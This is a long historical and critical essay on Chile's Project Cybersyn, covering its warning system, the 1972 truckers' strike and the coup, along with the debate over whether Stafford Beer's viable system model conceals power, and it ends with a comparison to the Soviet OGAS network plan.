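Beer's algedonic procedure called for each warning to go first to the plant concerned. But Benadof told Medina in 2002 that his office received the firms' figures every afternoon, ran them through the mainframe and sent the results by telex to the control room at CORFO. By his account, nobody notified the interventors or followed the algedonic procedure.

If Benadof was right, the system worked almost backwards, because CORFO could learn of a bad week at a textile mill before the computer had sent anything to the mill's own interventor. CORFO could also step in without waiting for an agreed recovery time to pass. The interventor would not have known what CORFO had seen, so could not have corrected a wrong figure or explained a misleading one. Fixing this would have taken no new equipment, because the same network could have printed the warning at the mill.

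Few people were better placed than Benadof to know where the results went when they left the computer. But his account is one man's memory after thirty years, and he may not have known what CORFO did next. Officials there may have passed the results to the mill by telephone. The documents that Gómez-Venegas reproduces do not settle the question. One is a printout from the permanent version of Cyberstride that ECOM filed as an "algedonic" report. It shows that the programs did produce something by that name, but its title does not identify the recipient. Another is a telex exchange between ECOM and CORFO from April 1973, which fits Benadof's account but is only one exchange.

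The factories, however, had been promised that the computer would inform "those concerned" of any abnormality and that people would solve problems where they arose. Álvarez quotes this promise from material that explained Cyberstride to its users. An interventor who read it would reasonably have expected to hear of any problem first.

Medina attributes the gap between design and practice to the project being unfinished, which is plausible. Beer had planned a full set of management levels for each plant, firm and sector, but these were never created, so there was often nobody in place to receive an alarm at the right level. The order in which the team built the system also mattered, because headquarters got its information before the rules that would have protected the plants from headquarters were in place.

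### Engineers, managers and workers

The engineers had been told to build each factory's model with its workers, but Medina found that they often talked down to the workers, or ignored them and dealt with the managers. Her source is Tomás Kohn, who modelled the textile industry for the project in his twenties. In 2019 Kohn told Gómez-Venegas that both technical skill and arrogance had driven the modelling. The engineers also tended to play down the project's politics and present it as a technical matter, which helped them avoid disputes in the plants.

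Gómez-Venegas goes further than Medina and doubts that workers had a real part in the modelling, even in the plans. The instructions to the engineers are evidence against this, as are the team's plans to train workers' committees and to give each factory a simple operations room with blackboards instead of screens. The two historians largely agree on what happened. The coup came before the training could have any effect, and most workers never knew that Cybersyn existed.

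The managers were not much more interested. In April 1973 Kohn wrote to Beer that he had not seen a single manager who was moved by the project's central idea, a revolution in management. Only a few members of the team itself seemed to understand the concepts. He thought people accepted the work to the extent that it gave them tools for managing more effectively in the traditional way, and he warned that the team could end up adding to the bureaucracy if it was not careful. Kohn had seen mainly one industry, but his letter is better evidence than most of the later interviews because he wrote it at the time and was telling Beer something Beer did not want to hear.

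The sources describe workers using the figures for their own purposes at only one plant, Mademsa, which made electrical equipment. Its interventor, Raimundo Beca, recalled that charting the main production indices motivated the employees, who used the numbers to argue for bonuses and to encourage collective output over individual results. This seems to have benefited the workers, since a bonus claim is harder to refuse when both sides have the same figures. They could argue from the charts without Cyberstride's calculations of the probability of a step change.

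Beca was not a typical interventor, however. He was also the general manager of ECOM, the company that ran Cyberstride, and in April 1973 he became head of a new informatics directorate at CORFO. He had strong reasons to make the system work at Mademsa and to remember it as a success. Mademsa stopped all work on Cybersyn when he left. The workers could use the indices only while a sympathetic interventor supplied them, and they had no power to keep the system going without him.

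Beer noticed some of this and objected. During the project's second year, he argued that workers should build the models instead of relying on experts, and he wrote to Allende about it. Not all of his colleagues agreed. One of them, Herman Schwember, later wrote that workers needed effective channels for feedback at every level, but also had to learn to accept expert advice and even demand it when necessary.

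Medina also points out that Beer designed the operations room on the assumption that the men in its chairs could not type. He was pleased that the big buttons would remove the need for a "girl" between them and the machinery. The project used "worker" to mean someone on the factory floor, which excluded office staff. If Gómez-Venegas is right about who typed in the daily figures, the system depended on women whom its plans for participation left out.

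Raúl Espejo, who directed the project in Chile, eventually came to a similar view of its weaknesses. Álvarez and Gutiérrez report in *El proyecto Cybersyn* that he thought firms communicated very little with one another, partly because of the equipment but mainly because of the culture and the design. In his view, the team had built a technology for conversation without designing the conversations, and had included people without giving them a method to make their inclusion meaningful.

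### The October strike

The project's biggest test came in October 1972, when an association of truck owners with 40,000 members went on strike to stop the government from setting up a state trucking body alongside it. The owners refused to carry food, fuel or raw materials, and they blocked roads, sometimes violently. Shopkeepers, professional associations, bank employees and some student groups joined in, and some businesses locked out their own workers. Hoarding made the shortages worse. Medina writes that the strikers had substantial financial support from the United States government and looked able to shut the country down indefinitely.

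Chile is more than 4,000 kilometres long, so without trucks its cities would soon have run short of food. Flores proposed a central command post in the presidential palace that would bring together the President, the cabinet, the leaders of the coalition parties and the national labour federation. Each could then reach people in their own organisations who were able to act. Around this post he set up specialised centres for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Some were in the palace and others at CORFO or the economics ministry. Telex machines connected them, and many of these were already in place because of Cybersyn.

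The industrial centre at CORFO had twenty telex machines, and Beer estimated that the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. According to Medina, these messages helped the government keep track of its trucks, learn which roads were open, and send fuel and materials where people most needed them. The government also extended the network beyond industry.

Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina that the network let the government coordinate about 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 truckers. With so few trucks, each one's cargo and route mattered a great deal. Suppose a truck is taking flour to a town that has enough for three days, while the next town has run out. A dispatcher who learns this by telex can divert the truck, and one who also learns that the main road is blocked can send it another way. In Ashby's terms, the network gave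 the government more possible responses with the same number of trucks.

People read the messages, decided what to do and typed the replies. Medina describes no part for Cyberstride in this work, and it is hard to see how it could have helped. The program was designed to distinguish real changes from noise, but in October the strike on the roads had caused a change that nobody doubted was real. If a hundred factories had set off alarms on the same morning, ministers would have learned only that there was a strike. The program also covered few plants and was probably still being moved between computers. A ten-year simulation of the economy would not have helped anyone find diesel, and the operations room was not finished.

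How much difference the telex made is less certain. Members of the project and outsiders who had used the network during the strike agreed that it had helped the government survive. Their agreement carries some weight because the outsiders had no invention to defend. But nobody can say what would have happened without the network. As Gómez-Venegas describes, Chile had had a public telex network since 1959 and had greatly extended it in 1967. The government also had telephones. Cybersyn added telex machines in the right factories, a large message centre at CORFO and people who already knew how to use both. Flores's idea of putting the decision-makers in one room, which needed no computer, may have mattered just as much.

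Ending the strike on 2 November required a major political concession from Allende, who brought three senior military officers, including Prats, into his cabinet. Medina considers the strike a turning point, after which the opposition kept the government permanently on the defensive, struggling just to stay in power. Prats toured the operations room that December and took an interest in its military uses.

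During the strike, the network served the centre, where a few rooms received news and sent out instructions. This was consistent with Beer's theory, which allows a higher level to step in when the lower ones cannot cope, and no single factory could have reopened a blocked road. But the centre kept its new source of information after the emergency ended.

### Power after the strike

Allende made Flores minister of economics, which Flores attributed to his work during the strike. In a letter of 6 November, Schwember wrote that the team's real power and influence were growing beyond its wildest fantasies. CORFO's staff began writing a daily report on the state of the country, which a messenger carried to the palace. It summarized production, transport and bottlenecks in charts that a busy person could follow. The data were a few days old, whereas the government had previously waited about six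 months for economic statistics. The reports continued into September 1973, and Medina regards them as a considerable advance.

The presidential palace received a regular overview of industry, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Beer had planned for it to hear only about failures that nobody lower down could fix. The overview may have been Cybersyn's most useful product in ordinary times. It was a great improvement for a government that had been working with half-year-old figures, but it did little to free the factories from central interference.

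Flores was losing faith in what technology could do. He still found Cybersyn useful, but as minister he faced runaway inflation, falling copper prices, a lack of foreign credit, a black market and the threat of a coup. The software tracked materials and finished goods inside factories, so it could not help with most of these problems. Beer later conceded that the model had not adequately represented the changes of the Allende years, because many of them concerned how people managed the economy rather than who legally owned it. In February 1973 he complained that his relationship with Flores, which had worked splendidly when Flores was a more junior official, had almost completely collapsed.

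Beer's plans were growing. In November 1972 he told Espejo that the team was only beginning to reform the whole process of government, a task he estimated to be two orders of magnitude larger than Cybersyn. By December he wanted cybernetics to regulate distribution and consumption as well as production. Some colleagues told him this was not politically realistic. In May 1973 Espejo wrote that he thought ideological problems were secondary for the government in the short term, and that the way to dismantle the bureaucracy was to build models that produced effective economic solutions. Beer found this attitude increasingly frustrating. The project's two founders no longer agreed on its purpose, and its director in Chile held a third view.

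On 7 January 1973 the *Observer*, a British Sunday paper, covered Cybersyn under the headline "Chile Run by Computer". It reported that Chile had begun operating the first computer system designed to control an entire economy, and that the builders had kept it secret to avoid charges of "Big Brother" tactics. The *St. Petersburg Times* in Florida reprinted the story with a cartoon of a computer using binoculars to watch a small man in a Mexican sombrero. In Chile, the magazine *Ercilla* wrote about the "Big Brother" of Mr Beer, and the right-leaning *Qué Pasa* reported a secret plan by which the government "controls us by computer". Medina recounts that *Qué Pasa* also wondered whether the computers had studied inflation, shortages and queues.

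The *Observer*'s story was false as a description of Chile in January 1973. The system processed figures from about twenty factories, often late, and was not running the country. Herb Grosch, an American computer expert who had advised the previous Chilean government, made nearly the opposite complaint in a letter to *New Scientist*. He refused to believe that Beer's team could have got such a model working in a few months on such primitive equipment, and he was closer to the truth than the *Observer* about what the system could do. But he also called the concept beastly, and thought it a good thing for Chile that it was still only a nightmare. If CORFO really was receiving results that the factories never saw, the fear of surveillance had a better basis than the press knew.

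### Tools without the whole

After reading about Cybersyn, the governments of Brazil, then a military dictatorship, and South Africa, then under apartheid, invited Beer in 1973 to build similar systems. Beer lamented to Espejo that this put him in a false position. He also said members of Chile's opposition parties had written to congratulate him on the design while rejecting its emphasis on worker participation.

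All these admirers thought they could take the useful machines without the politics, and Beer feared that the Chilean government might do the same. In his paper *On Decybernation*, dated 27 April 1973, he warned that adopting only some components would produce an old system of government with new tools. If others took the invention apart, he wrote, the tools would no longer be the ones his team had made and could become "instruments of oppression".

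Events in Chile partly support his view. The government had already adopted the telex network but not the rest of the system, and if Benadof's memory is right, Cyberstride was running without the recovery times and private warnings that would have let plants govern themselves. Without them, it was a way for CORFO to watch the plants. The same program could serve either purpose, depending on who received the printouts.

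The warning is weaker as a defence of the whole design. Any government will adopt a large system in pieces, starting with those that suit it, so a design that is safe only when complete will be unsafe for years. Beer's argument also made the theory hard to fault, since he could blame any bad result on whatever was still missing. The telex network, the component that Chile did use by itself, was not oppressive in any ordinary sense. It helped get food to people during the strike.

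### September 1973

Work continued through the winter. In June, ECOM and ENTEL agreed to plan a service that would let computers in different cities exchange data directly. Álvarez connects this plan to what the two companies had learned from Cybersyn. On 8 September Allende sent word that he wanted the operations room moved to the presidential palace, where it would be beside his office. It was the only such room in existence, and Beer had hoped that workers' committees would one day use rooms like it.

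Nobody could have said at that point whether Cybersyn made factories run better. Finding out would have required comparing plants that used the system with similar plants that did not, to see whether the first group recovered faster from breakdowns. The plants that had joined were a poor sample for this, because the system had reached large firms first and depended on willing interventors. Inflation, shortages and strikes were also disrupting production everywhere, and would have hidden any modest effect. More time would have helped with some of these problems, but there was a more basic obstacle to testing Beer's central claim that a plant would manage itself well if it got its own warnings first and had a fixed time to act on them. If interventors were not getting the warnings, that claim was never tested, and neither the success of the telex network in October nor the fall of the government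 can show whether it was right.

The coup began in Valparaíso on the morning of 11 September. By noon, jets were firing rockets at the palace, and by two o'clock Allende was dead. Espejo and the project's coordinator, who had joined only that June, left CORFO's headquarters with four packets of copied project documents. The coordinator later told Medina that they had risked their lives to do this.

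The new military government at first tried several times to understand Cybersyn's theory and equipment. Officers questioned members of the team, as well as computer experts who had never worked on it. When these attempts failed, the military dismantled the operations room, and one of its members took a knife and stabbed each of the slides made for the room's screens. By 1975, as Medina notes, the regime had adopted the programme of the "Chicago Boys", economists trained in the monetarist ideas of Milton Friedman, which meant selling most of the nationalised firms and dismissing 80,000 government employees. Cybersyn was meant to help the state run those firms and raise their output without putting people out of work.

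## The dispute over whether the viable system model hides power

The argument over Cybersyn's theory began while Allende was still president, when John Adams reviewed Beer's February 1973 lecture, *Fanfare for Effective Freedom*, for the magazine *Science for People*. His review was titled "Chile; everything under control". Patrick Rivett, Peter Checkland and Werner Ulrich added criticisms between 1977 and 1981. All four suspected that the viable system model let some people direct others while making the arrangement look like biology or engineering. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, quoted their arguments at length and tried to answer them on Beer's behalf.

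### Master and slave alike

Adams began with the model's generality, which Beer was proud of. Beer's diagram fits any viable system, so nobody can tell from it how the people at the top got there. Adams called it a computerised "model of a tyranny" and wrote that it works for a worker and a minister just as it works for a dog and its trainer, a private and a general, or a slave and a master.

Adams also attacked Beer's claim that liberty must be a computable function of effectiveness for any system whose objectives are known. He suggested shortening this to "Liberty is Control", so that workers could chant it along with "War is Peace". His serious objection was to the condition that objectives are known, because Chileans in 1973 were fighting over what the country's objectives should be and who should set them. In such a conflict, a better instrument of control helps whichever side holds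 it. Adams thought Beer and Allende had treated such disagreement as a remote possibility.

Thomas concedes more of this than he seems to notice. He argues that the model is a scientific description, so it is free of values and nobody can blame it for how people use it. This is a fair defence against the charge of tyranny. Double-entry bookkeeping works equally well for a cooperative and a slave plantation, and nobody calls it a model of slavery. But the defence also gives up the claim Beer most wanted to make, that he had found a way to design freedom. If the model fits a plantation as well as a cooperative, workers cannot tell whether their organisation is free by checking that it has all five of the model's systems.

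Adams was less fair in comparing Beer to B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who wanted to design cultures by controlling behaviour. Beer meant his alarms to leave the remedy to the plant.

Beer's defenders have largely conceded that the model depends on agreement. *The Viable System Model* (Beckford 1993), a doctoral thesis that favours Beer, follows the systems theorists Robert Flood and Michael Jackson in recommending the model for complex situations where people share goals or can readily agree on them. Espinosa (2023) also includes a shared ethos and purpose among the things that help an organisation respond to change. A textile company might meet the condition of shared goals if its owners and weavers all want to keep the mills open. If the owners would rather sell the land, the company does not meet it, and the model gives the weavers no way to contest the sale.

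### Who defines the whole

Rivett, an operational researcher, asked in 1977, "Who controls the controller?" The question is awkward for Beer's recursive model because, although a plant's managers are kept in check by the level above them, and that level by the next, the top level has nothing above it.

Beer's answer was to make the hierarchy circular. As Beckford reads Beer's *Designing Freedom*, System 5 creates the identity that holds an organisation together, but in a democracy the people in System 1 determine that identity and so set the limits of their own freedom. Beckford thought Switzerland, with its federal structure and frequent referendums, perhaps came closest to this.

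Beer designed the upward half of the circle in much more detail than the half that would let people control the top. If a mill does not repair its looms in the agreed time, an alarm goes up automatically and the level above can step in. If the company's managers forget to order yarn, the mill's output falls and an alarm also goes up, but it goes first to the managers who caused the problem. If they ignore it, the next level may intervene, but the weavers have no right to do so themselves after seven days. The top level has nobody above it to receive an alarm. Even with Cyberfolk's meters, ministers would have had no obligation to act.

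Checkland, a systems theorist at Lancaster University, raised a related objection in his 1980 review of Beer's *The Heart of Enterprise*. Beer would give an operating unit only as much freedom as the cohesion of the whole system allows. But nobody can say what cohesion requires until someone has defined the system, and Checkland thought Beer defined it "monolithically", as if everyone saw the same whole. Whoever defines the system therefore also decides how free its units can be. Checkland called this a "negative utopia" and said it ought to scare us.

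Beer wrote that the higher level must intervene to some extent but "should make only that degree of intervention that is required to maintain cohesiveness". This rule is useful because it would stop a head office from telling weavers how to thread a loom. But it does not answer Checkland's objection, because how much intervention is required depends on what the managers are trying to hold together.

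Suppose a company has three mills. Two make a profit of 4 a week each and the third loses 10, so the company loses 2. Managers who see the whole as a company that has to pay its way might conclude that nothing milder than closing the third mill would work, since that would turn the loss into a profit of 8. If they saw the whole as three towns that need jobs, closing the mill would destroy part of what they are supposed to preserve, and the smallest intervention might be a subsidy of 2 a week. Managers could reach either decision while sincerely following Beer's rule and using the same accounts.

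Beer partly acknowledged the problem. In the book that Checkland reviewed, Beer described freedom as a computable function of "systemic purpose as perceived", so someone has to perceive that purpose. Thomas likewise explains that, in Beer's theory, only an observer can define the criteria that identify a system. But a weaver and a minister are both observers, and the theory does not help anyone choose between them.

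### Autonomy as the safeguard

Raúl Espejo, who directed Cybersyn in Chile, has spent much of his career since then developing the model. His *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) relies on autonomy to protect against abuse. He starts from Ashby's law, by which managers have too little variety to deal with most problems themselves. They can try to reduce the variety they face by command, as Espejo says they did in the Soviet Union and most likely still do in capitalist firms, but this destroys the autonomy of the people they depend on. On this view, managers who understand Ashby's law have a practical reason to leave people alone, whatever their politics.

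Espejo also uses variety to explain power. When people have agreed on a purpose, those who can make finer distinctions and have more ways to act have more influence over what happens. Giving weavers better information and more options should therefore shift some power towards them. This seems right, but it depends on the agreement that Adams said was missing.

Beckford extends the point about autonomy into a prediction. He concedes that people can use the model autocratically in the short term, but he thinks an organisation run this way will fail in the long run because its managers will have to spend heavily on policing, while people who do not share the official goals will quietly pursue their own, as drinkers did in America under Prohibition. His evidence includes the French and Russian revolutions and the economic weakness of the former communist countries.

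This evidence is weak. The French monarchy lasted for centuries before the revolution. If a theory predicts that every autocracy will fall but gives no date, a long-lived autocracy can never count against it. Chile is also an awkward example for Beckford, because Allende's government lasted less than three years and the military regime that replaced it stayed in power until 1990.

Even if the prediction were right, it would support only the freedom to choose how to pursue a goal that someone else has set. Under Ashby's law, a general who wants to win a war has a reason to give junior officers a lot of discretion over how to take a hill, because they can see the ground and headquarters can't. The law gives the general no reason to let them vote on whether to take the hill, and none of them can call off the war.

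Espejo's view of governance changed after he left Chile. In the 1980s he worked with Checkland, whom he credits with showing how important it is to clarify an organisation's purposes before studying its structure. Espejo then devised a method that begins by naming an organisation's inputs, what it turns them into, and its suppliers, actors, customers, owners and any outsiders who can intervene. Anyone applying the method to a textile mill would at least put the division of power on paper, because they would have to write down that the weavers are actors and that someone else, the owner, regulates the process.

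By 2022 Espejo was describing governance as a set of relationships among people. The relationship that holds an organisation together may rest on mutual respect or on the authoritarian tendencies of those in charge. Another, which he calls inclusion, connects policy makers to the people they answer to, and he cites Allende's remark about the people as an example. This brings him much closer to the critics, since he now accepts that organisations with the same five functions can treat their members very differently.

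Espejo admits that Cybersyn's promise of democracy "remains a utopia today". He attributes this partly to people's unwillingness to give up old power structures. Elsewhere in the same article, he attributes hierarchy to poor variety engineering, meaning a failure to match an organisation's responses to the complexity it faces. If hierarchies exist because managers lack good tools, better tools should loosen them. But if people preserve hierarchies because they benefit from them, they will probably use better tools to keep them in place.

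### Choosing what to work for

Ulrich's objection, published in 1981, is the most developed of the four. He borrowed Kant's distinction between theoretical reason, which explains what is, and practical reason, which guides people in deciding what ought to be. In his terms, a system has intrinsic control if it can keep itself stable without an external controller, and intrinsic motivation if it is responsible for choosing its own purposes. Ulrich argued that Beer's ideal of viability combines intrinsic control with extrinsic motivation, so that a plant can run itself very well while someone else chooses its purpose.

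Ulrich thought Cybersyn's built-in purpose was efficient production. The system might help workers meet that purpose, but it did not help them question it. He concluded that Cybersyn "helped" workers only to become better tools of production, and that it was closer to "managerial fascism" than to democratic socialism.

Critics can make this argument without using the word fascism. A mill's workers' committee might repair every fault on time without help from the firm, but believe that the mill should make cheap blankets for people nearby instead of suit cloth for export. The mill's productivity index would be excellent, so no alarm would sound, and the committee would have no standard way to tell the firm that the product was wrong. The firm would pay attention only if the output of suit cloth fell, and it would treat the drop as a fault.

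Thomas replies by drawing on the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who pictured a person's freedom as a playing space. People may be free in any of three senses: few obstacles prevent them from doing what they want within the space, the space is large and gives them a wide range of choice, or they have a say in who or what sets its limits. Ayer thought these senses were logically independent and that no established rule ranked them.

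To illustrate freedom from obstacles, Thomas imagines a conference delegate who wants tea in the morning and coffee at lunch. She can do as she likes if the caterers have both drinks and she can tell them which one she wants, which is an example of Ashby's law. A longer menu would give her a wider range of choice. She would need some influence over the menu to have a say in that range.

Thomas thinks Ulrich overlooked the value of giving people a wider range of options. Allende's coalition had estimated that half a million Chilean families were homeless, that another half a million lacked adequate sewage disposal, drinking water or light, and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. More food, cement and cloth would greatly widen what these people could do with their lives, so Thomas doesn't consider making industry more productive a narrow aim.

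That reply doesn't address Ulrich's objection, which was that workers had no part in choosing the purpose. They could object to this even if the purpose were excellent. The reply would be a good one to someone who thought production had nothing to do with freedom. Thomas himself quotes an example from Ayer that Ulrich could have used. In a scientifically planned society, people might have plenty of choices and few obstacles, but Ayer thought nearly everyone would still judge them unfree, because others had settled the pattern of their lives in advance.

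Thomas finds little in Beer's work about who sets the range. He points to *Decision and Control*, where Beer discusses the philosopher C. S. Peirce's four ways of settling beliefs: conditioning, authority, reasoning from the axioms of one's language, and science. Beer preferred science, but a minister may reach a decision scientifically without consulting any weavers.

To judge Chile, Thomas then turns to Karl Popper, who thought political philosophers should ask how institutions can keep bad rulers from doing too much damage, rather than who ought to rule. Popper called a state politically free if its citizens can in practice change the government without bloodshed when a majority wants to. Thomas judges that Allende, who had sat in the Senate for twenty-five years and lost three presidential elections, believed in this kind of freedom. That judgement seems fair, and it counts against Adams's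 talk of tyranny.

Thomas's argument does not answer Ulrich's criticism of the model. Thomas acknowledges that making such a judgement requires going outside Beer's writings on cybernetics. The safeguard he identifies is the power to remove a government, which Chile's constitution provided. The officers who overthrew Allende then tried to understand Cybersyn, which was based on the same theory but no longer had that safeguard.

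Thomas also applies Popper's test only to the national government. Beer said that every level from the working group to the nation has the same structure, so it seems reasonable to ask at each level whether people can remove those who direct them. The government appointed the interventors who ran many Chilean factories. Thomas's remedy for a weaver who objected to what the mill was making was to wait for an election and hope that enough other voters cared about the mill's output.

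Ulrich later developed an alternative, boundary critique, which *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) explains as a tool for reflective professional practice. Its users question whom and what a plan takes into account or leaves out. In Chile, it could have made the engineers ask whose purposes a mill should serve before they drew its flow chart. But boundary critique only raises questions, so a ministry could listen carefully to the weavers' answers and still go on making suit cloth.

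### Could anything refute the model?

Although Thomas defends Beer, he finds it hard to imagine an observation that would refute the model as an account of social organisations, because any supposedly viable organisation depends on so many conditions. If a firm with all five functions goes bankrupt, a defender of the model can blame the market. Beckford's thesis applies the model to a car dealership, two companies that he calls Finco and Cakes, a classroom, and Beckford himself. If one person can count as a viable system with all five functions, it is hard to think of an organisation that couldn't.

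The dispute is difficult partly because the model's supporters disagree about what kind of thing it is. Jackson favours what he calls a structuralist reading, in which people choose an identity and a purpose for their organisation, and certain structural laws then determine how they must design it to achieve that purpose. This claim could turn out to be false. Espejo and Roger Harnden, by contrast, treat such models as aids to conversation about complex social issues, which can be helpful or useless but not false. Someone who presents the model as a law when recommending it and as a conversation aid when challenged can therefore evade any evidence against it.

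In *Governance for intelligent organizations*, Schwaninger (2018) combined case studies with a large-sample study, found that both supported the model, and concluded that a high degree of confidence in it is justified. Studies like these can test, and could refute, the useful claim that organisations that perform all five functions well do better than those that don't. Suppose researchers scored 200 firms in advance and found that 100 had a working System 4, the planning function, and 100 had none. If 80 firms in each group were still going ten years later, a supporter would have to explain why planning had made no difference. Scoring the firms in advance would stop anyone from claiming afterwards that the survivors had a rudimentary System 4.

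Good results on such a test would not settle the dispute about power. A profitable textile company with excellent coordination, planning and policy would count as a success for the model even if its weavers had no say in any of them. To test Beer's political hopes, a researcher would have to measure something else, such as how often workers' objections had changed their organisation's goals.

### Organisations without owners

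Power can be unequal even in organisations whose members govern themselves, without owners or ministers at the top. In *Dis/agreement in participatory organisations*, Fox (2023) studied five participatory organisations, including the Suma cooperative and the Cloughjordan ecovillage, using interviews, texts, observation and personal experience. Fox identifies knowledge of the model as another source of power in such groups. The few people who master its vocabulary can become a kind of priesthood, while everyone else gets tired of hearing about it, which Fox calls "VSM fatigue". Cybersyn's engineers had a similar advantage over the workers' committees.

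One of Fox's remedies is "low cybernetics", which means explaining the ideas in language that suits the group using them. At Suma this involved a picture of a doughnut, and other people have explained the model with a bicycle or a jellyfish. This should help members take part in designing their organisation, although whoever chooses the picture can still influence how they understand the model.

Fox's other proposal departs further from Beer. Drawing on the philosopher Jacques Rancière, Fox treats disagreement as part of democracy and wants cybernetic organisations to make "spaces of dissent" for it. Beer's alarm system passes a deviation that lasts too long to somebody higher up to solve. That makes sense for a fault in a limestone crusher, but when a member has argued for three years that the cooperative should stop opening new shops, nothing has broken down, and the member may be right.

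The organisations in the study were small, and some participants dropped out, so it is weak evidence about national industries. A space for dissent could also become a suggestion box. Its value depends on whether people who win an argument there can change the decision.

Other supporters of the model have also tried to fill this gap. Espinosa (2025), in *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach*, responds to Jackson's old charge that the model cannot deal with individual, social and political issues, and argues that Jackson has become more sympathetic over the years. *New Horizons for VSM* (2025), a talk based on work with utilities, healthcare and large mergers, argues that power dynamics and relationships affect viability as much as structure does. Its proposed remedies include conversational techniques and "requisite virtues" such as humility and listening.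 These would probably improve many meetings, but a weaver cannot rely on a consultant's humility after the consultant leaves.

In *Purposeful Evolution in Organisational Cybernetics*, Osejo-Bucheli (2026) tries to build purpose into the theory through adaptation that preserves a system's identity. This addresses how an organisation as a whole might have a purpose, but Ulrich asked which of its members get to choose that purpose, and some members may want the organisation's identity to change.

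### Applying Beer's maxim to his model

Beer used the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" to challenge official statements of purpose. He thought there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults while he waited. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up capital in spares, but from Beer's position as a customer, the purpose of its system was not to supply them.

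By this standard, Beer's hopes for the model do not count as its purpose. In Chile, the parts of Cybersyn that worked mostly informed the government, and nobody showed that they made the plants more autonomous. After the coup, Espejo's consulting firm worked for companies such as Hoechst, Hydro Aluminium and 3M. He found that these clients cared less about his software than about understanding how their own organisations worked. Cooperatives have used the model too, but much of its use has been in helping managers diagnose and redesign organisations they already controlled. That makes it look more like management consultancy than like liberation or tyranny.

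A defender could reasonably object to the Chilean part of this verdict, because "constantly fails" implies a long record, while Cybersyn lasted less than two years and was never finished. Beer also held that observers attribute purposes to systems, so the car company and its customer could both be right. This view makes the maxim less decisive than it sounds, but it also lets a weaver's description of what the system does count alongside the minister's.

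The maxim causes more trouble for Beer's claim that liberty is computable once a system's objectives are known. He would have to say whether he meant the declared objectives or those inferred from what the system does. Suppose a ministry says it wants workers to participate, but its system is used only to supervise them. Beer would ignore his own maxim if he used the declared objective, but using the observed one would mean calculating how much freedom is compatible with supervision. The workers would have good reason to reject that answer even if the calculation were correct.

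### Freedom in how to act and a say over ends

Distinguishing operational autonomy from a say over ends clarifies much of the dispute. People have operational autonomy if they can decide how to do their work and deal with problems without asking permission. They have a say over ends if they can help choose what the work is for, and can replace those who choose badly. Junior officers who decide how to take a hill have operational autonomy but no say over ends. Members of a cooperative may vote on its annual plan and still have very little autonomy, because they then have to follow a strict rota.

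Beer designed operational autonomy in detail, with agreed measures, private warnings and time limits. His model leaves decisions about ends to System 5, and it was Allende who said that the people belonged there. Ulrich and Checkland were right that the design does not put them there, though autonomy is still valuable, as Espejo argued.

However, autonomy is less secure without a say over ends. Beer's practical argument for leaving a mill alone was that head office did not have enough variety to run it, which was a safe assumption in 1972. If head office acquired machines that could handle the detail, the argument would no longer hold, and weavers who had never had a say over ends would have no way to insist on still being left alone.

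## Attempts in the Soviet Union and Uruguay

Beer assumed that a head office could never follow hundreds of factories in detail, but Viktor Glushkov, a leading Soviet computer scientist, thought that a government with enough computers could follow thousands. He proposed a national network, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, almost a decade before Cybersyn, and the Soviet leadership refused to fund it in 1970. Uruguay's government had more success with a much smaller system, which reached the president's office in 1988 with Beer as an adviser.

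Cybersyn had less than two years in a country disrupted by strikes, so it is hard to tell from Chile alone which of its problems came from the idea and which from the circumstances. The Soviet Union and Uruguay are useful comparisons because the Soviet Union had plenty of time and Uruguay was at peace.

### Twenty thousand terminals

In the early 1950s the Soviet press called cybernetics a pseudoscience. By 1961 the Communist Party had written it into its programme and newspapers were calling computers "machines of communism" (Slava Gerovitch, *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet*, 2009). Benjamin Peters suggests in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012) that cybernetics won wide support because scientists fed up with political oppression liked its neutral mathematical language, while officials hoped to use it to control information without Stalin's violence.

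In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed linking computers at large factories and government agencies into one management system for the economy. Peters's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (2009) concludes that Kitov was apparently the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use. According to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), Kitov never got the support of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

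Glushkov's 1962 plan had three tiers. Up to 20,000 terminals, in factories and other economically important sites, would send figures over the existing telephone lines. Up to 200 computing centres in the larger cities would process them, with one centre in Moscow above them. Any terminal could also contact any other. Glushkov wanted the network to carry electronic payments too, and hoped the country could eventually do without money. *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay published by the research centre CIRSD, explains that the state would still run the economy by plan rather than by market prices, but computer models would speed up its decisions.

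Glushkov's three tiers look a little like Beer's levels of recursion, but they were stages that data passed through on its way to a plan, whereas managers at each of Beer's levels were entitled to try to solve a problem first.

Suppose a pipe mill kept 500 tonnes of steel in reserve in case a delivery was late. Its ministry might have known and kept quiet, because the reserve helped the ministry meet its own targets. If the mill's stock figures had gone by wire to a regional centre and then to Moscow, the central planners would also have seen the steel and could have sent it to a mill under another ministry. Payments would have gone over the network too, so whoever ran it would have known who had paid whom without asking the Ministry of Finance.

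### Why the ministries objected

Glushkov took the plan to the Politburo, the Party's top committee, on 1 October 1970. He estimated that the network would cost at least 100 billion roubles and save about five times the investment over the first fifteen years. He also warned that without it, the economy would be in such difficulty by the late 1970s that the leadership would have to reconsider it anyway. The Politburo rejected the plan, and the Party congress of 1971 endorsed only an expansion of local information systems.

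The Central Statistical Administration would have run OGAS, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw the network as a threat to his own ministry. Gerovitch and Peters think this kind of resistance explains most of the failure. In Gerovitch's account, computerised decision-making threatened the established hierarchy, and officials at every level delayed it with reviews, revisions and reorganisations until it stopped. They also wore down the economic reform that the network was meant to serve, which left the network without a definite purpose. Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* that ARPANET, the American military's research network, grew out of well-managed state subsidies and collaboration, while the Soviet attempts suffered from unregulated competition among state bodies, a reversal of the usual Cold War contrast.

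The best evidence for this view is a refusal recorded by one of the people involved. In the mid-1960s, economists from the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow asked the Ministry of Defence to open the network it was building to civilian use. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got nothing, and added, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." Organisations that owned a computer were just as unwilling to let outsiders use it.

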